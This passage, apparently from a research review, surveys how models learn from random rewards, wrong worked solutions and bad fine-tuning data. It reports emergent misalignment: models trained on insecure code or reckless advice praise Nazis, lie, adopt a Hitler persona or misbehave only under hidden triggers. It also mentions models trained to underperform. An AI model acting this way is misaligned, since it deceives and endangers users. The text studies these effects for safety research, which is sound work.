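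Work on larger models limited this conclusion. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that "negative" followed every good review. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones tended to follow it, even though it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. Reversed labels follow a consistent rule that a capable model can pick up, as the reliably wrong demonstrator's steps did, whereas random labels contain no rule and leave a model with only its own knowledge to use. A model that tolerates wrong labels in a prompt may therefore be learning little from the labels.

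### Large gains from coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, with the usual RLVR method but varied the reward. Some rewards were spurious, with either no correlation or a negative correlation with correctness. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 300 training steps, from a starting score of 49.4 percent.

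| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin flip has a J of zero as a checker, but rewarding Qwen at random still produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed at the same level or got worse with spurious rewards, so the explanation had to involve something particular to Qwen.

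Shao and colleagues found one such habit, which they call code reasoning. The model writes a program in its answer and works out the result without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90 percent.

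From these figures, the starting accuracy is about 49.4 percent (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0). If every answer used code and those answers stayed as accurate as before, the total would be 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code would then explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

A prompt can produce part of the improvement without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

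### Why random rewards have no average direction

In the plain policy gradient, each answer *y* to a prompt *x* changes the model in the direction

(r − b) ∇ log π(y|x),

where *r* is the reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. If the reward is independent of the answer, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

average update = average(r − b) × Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x).

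The sum runs over all possible answers. Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, the sum equals the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

A group with one right and one wrong answer shows the same thing without calculus. If the coin flips reward both answers or neither, the model doesn't change. If they reward only the right answer, the model moves toward it, and if they reward only the wrong one, it moves the same amount in the opposite direction. These last two cases are equally likely, so they cancel out on average.

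Individual updates still move the model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, calculated how much they vary. For coin-flip rewards and groups of *G* answers, leaving out some details of practical training,

covariance of the update = [(1 − 2^(1−G)) / G] × F.

*F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. It depends on the model and the prompt, so both influence where random updates can move the model. Groups of four give about 1.8 times as much variance as groups of eight. These updates gradually move the model away from its starting point, like the random walks in the maze. After several hundred steps, some runs may have produced a better model and others a worse one.

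Random changes can shift even a model's average performance. Suppose a model finds the right answer 10 percent of the time, and chance raises or lowers the natural logarithm of its odds by 1 with equal probability. Its success rate becomes either 23 or 4 percent, an average of about 14 percent. If the model starts at 90 percent, the same changes give 96 or 77 percent, an average of about 86 percent. In this example, randomness raises the weak model's average and lowers the strong one's, but in a real network the effect can go either way.

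Mao and colleagues proved that using a different answer key would leave the whole course of random-reward training unchanged. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts and chance.

### Clipping

One feature of GRPO could make random rewards change the model in a consistent direction. GRPO removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than a set fraction, here 20 percent, above what it was when the model wrote the answer. A token that started at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never applies. Shao and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry, which they call clipping bias, strengthens whatever the model already does often, such as reasoning in code.

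Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). When they trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped training signal was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the larger signal averages out to zero. The sum of random steps typically grows with the square root of their number, while the sum of steps in one direction grows in proportion to their number. A signal one seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about 17², or 289, steps if it always pointed the same way.

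Training without clipping is a better test. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. In a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps without clipping, although training became unstable and performance dropped sharply at around step 150. Clipping made the Qwen model's answers less varied and training without it made them more varied, but accuracy could rise in either case.

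Mao and colleagues also saw large gains in a set of 55 runs in which no token crossed the clipping limits. One of the runs with random rewards went from 16.0 to 85.5 percent. Clipping may influence the outcome in some settings, but it isn't necessary for a large gain.

### Memorized answers

Qwen's training data may have included the benchmark. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, gave models part of a test question and checked whether they could complete and answer it from memory. They found signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a later Qwen model, but not in Llama or OLMo.

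Yan and colleagues also tracked how predictable different parts of the text were to the Qwen model as it trained with rewards for wrong answers. On MATH-500, the answers became more predictable while the text as a whole became less so. For Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers traced the retrieval of memorized answers to layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen network. They could raise or lower its performance on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

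This is good evidence that spurious rewards can bring out memorized answers, but it does not show how much of the gain came from memorization. When Yan and colleagues chose questions for the internal analysis, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That partly assumes the conclusion, since a model could also start solving a question it had never seen.

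Tests on new questions give a cleaner comparison. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), correct rewards led to sustained gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, but random and wrong-answer rewards did not. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

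Memorization doesn't account for every gain. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as a leak-free control, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved with correct, wrong and random rewards. They suggest the model was presenting its solutions better or using a dormant ability. Mao and colleagues also found large gains in some runs on arithmetic problems they generated themselves.

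### Fewer wrong answers to reward by accident

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and 12 are correct. With correct rewards, the 12 right answers would beat the group's average by a combined 12 × (1 − 12/16), or 3. This is their advantage. Random rewards go to some wrong answers and miss some right ones. For n_c right answers in a group of *G*, the loss of advantage is

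average loss = n_c(G − n_c)/G, with a variance one quarter as large.

The average loss is 4 when 8 of the 16 answers are right, 3 when 12 are right, and 1.75 when 14 are right. This fits the observation that training is steadier for stronger models.

But the formula doesn't explain why those models improve. On average, right answers lose exactly the advantage that correct rewards would have given them, so their average advantage is zero. The average loss is also the same for 4 right answers as for 12. Chen and colleagues point out that when most answers are right, accidental rewards for wrong ones account for a smaller share of the loss. That makes random rewards less risky for a strong model, but they still don't favor right answers over wrong ones.

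Their experiments do suggest that the starting model's ability matters. When they trained models on past AIME problems with random rewards, two strong reasoning models improved early on, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated. On easier data, a Qwen math model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than the 7B model, even though its training data may also have included the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't be the explanation, partly because the Llama model that improved is not from the Qwen family. But they mention that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't rule out contamination.

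### The same answers, two learners

A stronger model also writes better training answers, so it is hard to tell whether the answers or the model's own state matters. Mao and colleagues separated the two using two versions of OLMo 2 7B. The earlier version was saved at the end of general pretraining. The later one had trained on another five billion tokens of a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused material.

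Each version wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers flipped a coin for every answer, then trained both versions on the same answers with the same coin flips. They did this 16 times. The table gives percentages correct on 200 other problems, with mean gains in percentage points.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Start | Mean gain over 16 runs | Best final score of 16 runs |
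|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more on average from either set of answers. The number of wrongly rewarded answers was the same for both learners, so it can't explain this difference. The score of 80 percent is also striking because the model that wrote the training answers was right only 2.5 percent of the time by the same measure. But it was one run in 16, and most of the other runs in that row ended below 20 percent.

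The statistical support is modest. Of the six tests Mao and colleagues planned, only one held up after they corrected for the number of tests. It showed that the later version's accuracy changed by a larger amount, up or down, with the earlier version's answers, but not that it improved more often.

The scores also depend on how much of the model's output is counted. Like the Llama model that kept writing after "George W. Bush", these models often answer a question and then invent another, and the scoring program could take its number from the invented part. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the next question, the earlier version started at 41.5 percent and fell to 28.8 or 21.2 percent on average, depending on who wrote the answers. The later version rose from 14.5 to 38.4 or 39.3 percent. The two versions still respond differently to training, but on this count the earlier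 one gets worse.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues define reachability as how far and how easily a model can improve from its current state, given a training method, a source of information and a limited amount of training. A test score before training may not reveal a model's reachability. Two versions of OLMo 2 from earlier in pretraining both scored 3.5 percent on the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, four runs from one version averaged about 5 percent, and four from the other averaged about 31 percent.

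The researchers describe three stages across 37 saved versions. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Later, correct rewards produced large gains, while random ones still helped little. At the end of general pretraining, the mean gains were 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. After training moved to more task-focused material, random rewards sometimes worked too. Of the random-reward runs, 15 of the 96 that started from this later phase finished at 50 percent or higher, compared with none of the 200 that started from general pretraining.

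Those successes were unreliable and incomplete. The mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across the 12 versions from the later phase. Another 20 runs reached 50 percent and then fell back below it, as one might expect when random rewards keep changing the model. All 15 successful runs also fell below 50 percent when the researchers required the answer on a separate, marked line, as the prompt had asked, and 11 of them scored zero. The models had become better at producing the right number but mostly failed to follow the requested format.

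So far, reachability is more a measurement than an explanation. The later phase of OLMo's training included grade-school math problems and also changed the learning rate. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might come from something as shallow as a better way of choosing the next word.

### Prompts made of random tokens

The same team also tested how much the training questions matter. They trained their last saved version of OLMo with random rewards on several kinds of prompt, then tested it on real arithmetic problems. Some prompts asked the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning but had random tokens in place of the question. Others were entirely random. The model scored 20.5 percent before this training.

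| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Runs ending at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math instruction and real math questions | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 15 |
| Math instruction and unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 1 |
| Math instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 |

One run whose prompts kept the math instruction rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent without meaningful questions or informative rewards. However, the mean score for prompts with the instruction was below the starting score. Only 4 of the 32 runs gained more than 10 points, too few to establish that the instruction made improvement more likely. There is stronger evidence that it made the model change more. Half of the runs with the instruction moved up or down by more than 10 points, and none of the runs without it did. The two sets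 of prompts also used somewhat different random tokens, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

Choosing the best run also adds information that the rewards did not contain, because identifying it requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues showed that picking one of *N* finished models supplies at most log₂ N bits about the answer key, or five bits for 32 runs. That is far less than thousands of correct rewards supply, but it is enough to tell an excellent model from a ruined one. A developer without an answer key should expect the mean score across runs rather than the best score, which shows what a run can reach by chance.

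Prompts also matter when they contain real questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that random rewards help only if training concentrates on a subject where the model already tends to be right. In their experiment, as summarized by Mao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained with random rewards on mathematics problems, but when it trained on ordinary conversations, it hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

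### When the ability isn't there

If training only brings out what a model can already do, it should fail to teach a behavior the model never produces. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5 percent of the time before training. It made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller Qwen model started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. Models that the researchers first trained to avoid the quotation also failed to learn the task, because they never produced anything that could earn a reward.

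This limit comes from the kind of reward. Clay and colleagues also tried rewards with partial credit, based on how many single-character changes would turn the model's text into the quotation. They report that with a sufficiently detailed and correct reward, reinforcement learning can teach behavior that the starting model almost never shows. Such a reward contains far more information about the goal than a coin flip does. Elicitation may therefore explain the effects of spurious rewards but not reinforcement learning in general.

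### Worked solutions that end in the wrong answer

Supervised fine-tuning is another test of this view, because the model learns to copy whole solutions, not just the habits that happened to earn a reward. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on long written-out reasoning. Its accuracy was only 3.2 percent lower when the training solutions ended in wrong answers than when they were fully correct. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered accuracy much more.

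In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of solutions more systematically. They had Google's Gemma 2 27B model write 64 solutions to each problem and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or correct solutions written by people. The table gives each model's highest test accuracy during training, in percent. Using the highest point somewhat inflates all of the results.

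| Task | Student | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | Gemma 2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Grade-school math | Llama 8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Competition math | Gemma 2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Competition math | Gemma 9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Python programs | Gemma 2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Python programs | Llama 8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
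| Python programs | Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | none | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | none | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | none | 18 | 34 |

On grade-school math, solutions with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, and both worked far better than human solutions. On competition math and programming, wrong solutions lowered scores by 2 to 6 points. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, they lowered scores by 16 to 20 points.

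Some of these gains look smaller when compared with prompting. On competition math, Gemma 2B scored 12 percent with no examples in its prompt and 17 percent with four. Fine-tuning on the wrong solutions raised its score to 19 percent, two points higher than with the four-example prompt.

### Who wrote the solutions

Chandra and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. They tested this by having Gemma 27B rewrite the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the rewritten versions raised Gemma 2B from 17 to 20 percent on competition math and Gemma 9B from 30 to 37 percent, the best result for that model. On programming, Qwen 1.5B rose from 28 to 46 percent. The rewriting was meant to preserve the reasoning, so the wording appears to have mattered a great deal.

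The ability of the model that writes the examples also matters. Llama models got worse when Geng and colleagues trained them to copy answers from weaker models. Chandra and colleagues' solutions came from a model at least three times the size of any model they trained. A strong model's failed attempt at a hard problem may contain better mathematics than a small model's usual work, so some of the gain could come from ordinary teaching rather than from bringing out abilities the small model already had.

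### How wrong the solutions were

A wrong final answer is a poor guide to the quality of a solution. Chandra and colleagues read 10 solutions by Gemma 27B with wrong final answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read 10 with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed.

In one of their examples, the model has to count the four-course programs a student can choose from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin if the program must include English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine: three with both mathematics courses, three with algebra alone and three with geometry alone. The model counted the programs with both mathematics courses three times and left out those with only one. It still got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so its solution was classed as "right".

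To see what happens when the reasoning itself is bad, the researchers asked Gemma 27B for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that had correct answers and trained Gemma 2B on the mixture.

| Share of completely flawed solutions | Accuracy on competition math |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

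Accuracy fell by 5 points when a quarter of the solutions were flawed and by 9 when half were. When all were flawed, the model did worse than before training. The familiar wording of these solutions did not make up for their bad reasoning. At the start of training, the model could predict them about as easily as the correct ones, and much more easily than the human-written ones.

The type of error matters too. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alex Havrilla and Maia Iyer, which found that models are robust to many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but very sensitive to errors that spoil every later step. This resembles the result for noisy labels, where scattered errors did less harm than consistent ones.

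### What the student already knew

The benefit of a wrong solution also depends on the student model. Qwen 1.5B solved 53 percent of the competition problems before fine-tuning, and no kind of solution helped it much. On Countdown, it solved none without examples and 9 percent with four examples. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions doubled that to 18 percent, while right ones raised it to 34 percent. The wrong solutions helped by showing how to approach the puzzle, since Chandra and colleagues had kept only those that followed its rules. To improve further, the student needed examples of operations that reached the target.

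Researchers can identify elicitation most easily when they have hidden an ability themselves, because they then know the model has it. Work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning found that weak demonstrations can help restore performance in models trained to underperform.

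## The view that models infer a bad character from bad examples

Chandra and colleagues judged their models by accuracy on mathematics, programming and puzzles. These tests would not show whether training on wrong solutions also changed how the models behave in other conversations. Since 2025, researchers have found that training on bad answers can cause such changes, sometimes drastic ones. One explanation is that the model also becomes more like the kind of author who would give those answers. On this view, a bad answer is evidence about its author, much as a step to the left was evidence about the demonstrator's goal.

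### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the reply did not mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior after training on bad examples from one narrow area.

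The original misalignment rates depended on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the team had picked afterward because they showed interesting behavior, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause.

| Training data | What the user asked for | Code in the replies | Broad misalignment on the original test |
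|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Insecure | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same program | Secure | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure data show that training on code is not enough to cause the effect. The educational data show that insecure code is not enough either, since the replies were the same as in the insecure data and only the requests differed.

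In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code in four models. A judge model scored the answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
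| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning in general.

### Why the request matters

Betley's team suggested that the educational data were harmless because a reader can explain the replies without assuming bad intentions. Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a well-meaning assistant writes insecure code 5 percent of the time when nobody asks for it, and a malicious one does so 90 percent of the time. Each insecure reply multiplies the odds in favor of the malicious assistant by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Even if the malicious assistant starts out a million times less likely, five such replies make it more likely. But if a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, and both assistants would supply it 95 percent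 of the time, the odds don't change, however many examples there are.

A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but fine-tuning can have a similar effect by strengthening patterns from pretraining that are already associated with such replies.

The control is not conclusive, because changing the request changes more than the apparent intent. A model that would already write insecure code for a teacher has less to learn from the educational data. The model may also learn to misbehave only when a request looks like those in training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this second possibility by putting the usual questions inside a message about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never did so on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either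 wording. GPT-4o models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time, even with the class message. A legitimate reason therefore removed most of the effect, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remained that the original test did not detect.

The evidence that a model can infer an author is clearer when the examples contain nothing bad. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Each answer is harmless and fits many people. After training on them, GPT-4.1 adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In one version, the researchers gave these answers a distinctive format and mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that models trained this way called themselves Hitler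 31 percent of the time when a question used that format, and 11 percent of their answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. The model must have connected the answers to a person it knew from pretraining, because copying harmless answers would not produce this behavior.

### Why the change is broad

Even if bad code suggests a bad author, a model could learn to be malicious only when writing code. Betley and colleagues discuss this problem using an experiment in which they trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of an assistant using 19th-century names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it lived in that century, giving the number of US states as 38 and citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

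Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character).

A modern assistant almost certainly would not produce these bird names. A 19th-century speaker probably would, and an assistant that is modern except when asked about birds would do so just as reliably. The first factor on the right is therefore the same for these two characters, so the choice between them depends on P(character), which represents how readily training arrives at each one. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad character is easier to reach because pretraining included many 19th-century authors and none who were old-fashioned only about birds.

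They offer this explanation after the fact, but some evidence from training on harmful data supports it. They cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues on bad medical advice, in which a narrowly misaligned model needed larger parameter changes than a broadly misaligned one to fit the training data equally well. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a related finding, that the broad solution consistently reaches a lower loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behavior on other subjects for the same training loss, but the search covered only one model and one dataset.

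If the formula is roughly right, good examples from outside the narrow area should make the broad character less likely, because a thoroughly bad author wouldn't have written them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. The good recipes limited the bad behavior to conversations about fish and the sea, but those conversations didn't have to involve recipes.

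Mixing ordinary conversations into the insecure code training data had a similar effect. When GPT-4o was trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful chat, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to plain questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the figure was 22.3 percent. A model can thus pass the standard test and still misbehave when something in a prompt resembles the bad training data.

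### Looking for the character inside the model

If training strengthens a bad character learned in pretraining, this might be detectable in the model's internal activity. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a sign at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first produced wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any subject, but not after training on right ones.

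The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after training on bad answers, selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm and satire.

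Reasoning models gave a more direct sign. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The rewards contained no bad text to copy, so this character must have come from the model itself.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a shared mechanism at a finer level. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads (components that move information between words) by how strongly each pushed the model's activity toward misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The table shows the effect of replacing the output of five heads in each copy with that of the same heads in the original model.

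| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, but the top heads clearly mattered more than random ones. The three datasets are also alike in form. In each, a person asks for advice and gets a reckless answer.

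That similarity may explain part of the overlap. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in differently trained models. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent.

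The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, for example by turning a wrong answer about blood donation into a short function. Across their tests, misalignment was about half as common with the code as with the same content written as advice. If a model responded only to what the content implied about its author, the format should have made less difference.

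Li and colleagues argue that the result is ordinary generalization from similar examples, not a switch to an evil persona. In their experiments, the trained model's answers tended to be worse when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal activity. The correlation between this distance and the badness of the answer averaged −0.73. When they told models without this training to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, but it ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the evil prompt produced almost the same pattern as training on insecure code.

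These findings rule out the idea that bad examples always give a model the same evil character. Both they and the fish recipes are compatible with a weaker version, in which a model learns different bad characters from different data and shows them mostly in situations similar to those in the data.

Some of the damage may come from a model partly losing its ability to keep characters distinct, rather than from taking on a new character. Costa and Vicente propose this explanation after asking models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings in 73 percent of its answers, up from 19 percent. It also answered less consistently when playing the same person. Training on secure code caused similar but smaller changes, with 48 percent extreme ratings, so a good part of the effect came from fine-tuning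 itself.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. But losing the habit of refusing can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training it on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### How common the effect is, and when it appears

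Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure code and on insecure code, twice each, then had them complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Only this model and Qwen3 235B gave significantly worse completions after insecure code in both runs. Three others gave worse completions in one run.

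Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size. However, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The data probably accounts for much of this difference, since that study used new datasets designed to produce the effect more reliably. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code, which has only a weak effect in most open models, to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned.

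The two kinds of data also differed in when misalignment appeared. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had mastered an average of 93 percent of the coding task before it became detectable. In five of seven such runs, stopping early would have left a model with at least 90 percent of the task learned and no detectable misalignment. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of its misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of its task performance. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of only 38.6 percent of the task, and stopping early never avoided it without losing a substantial part of what the model was supposed to learn.

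The models trained on code had almost finished learning the narrow task before the broad change showed, which is some evidence against the claim that a broad solution is easier to find. But a small change might have gone undetected for a while. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although their behavioral test showed no misalignment at that level. In their tests, misbehavior appeared once the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

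Bad examples from the same dataset also differ in their effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each piece of bad career advice contributed to misalignment in an OLMo model, then retrained the model on subsets of the data. When it was trained on all the data, about 45 percent of its answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The influence estimates identified the important examples better than a program that rates how harmful a text is, and the most influential examples differed from model to model.

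### What a single rate leaves out

Most studies report the share of answers that a judge model rates as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Vansh Gupta and colleagues showing that this share shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the threshold changes. Judge models' scores also match human scores only moderately. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, the correlation with their judge model's scores was 0.60.

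Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. Because some kinds were common before training, they measured each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, is a shift of 0.5. Among pairs of trained models with the same score on the original eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior. Training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the original questions, averaged over the eight models, but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on bad mathematics also produced a score of zero but shifted deception by 0.31. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due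 to chance.

Reports of how easily the effect goes away need similar caution. Wang and colleagues almost completely removed it from GPT-4o with 35 training steps on secure code or good health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

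### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Mathematics is the best subject for comparing these results with the wrong solutions that improved small models, because wrong mathematical answers rarely hurt anyone. Still, it was one of the eight subjects in which Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned, using wrong answers that they had asked a model to write.

The researchers got a different result with mistakes that people had made naturally. They trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human answers to mathematics questions and, separately, on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software. The toxic persona feature was barely active afterward. The models gave some misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent. Once the researchers excluded the versions that were too incoherent, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. Training on good human answers had much the same effect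 as training on bad ones.

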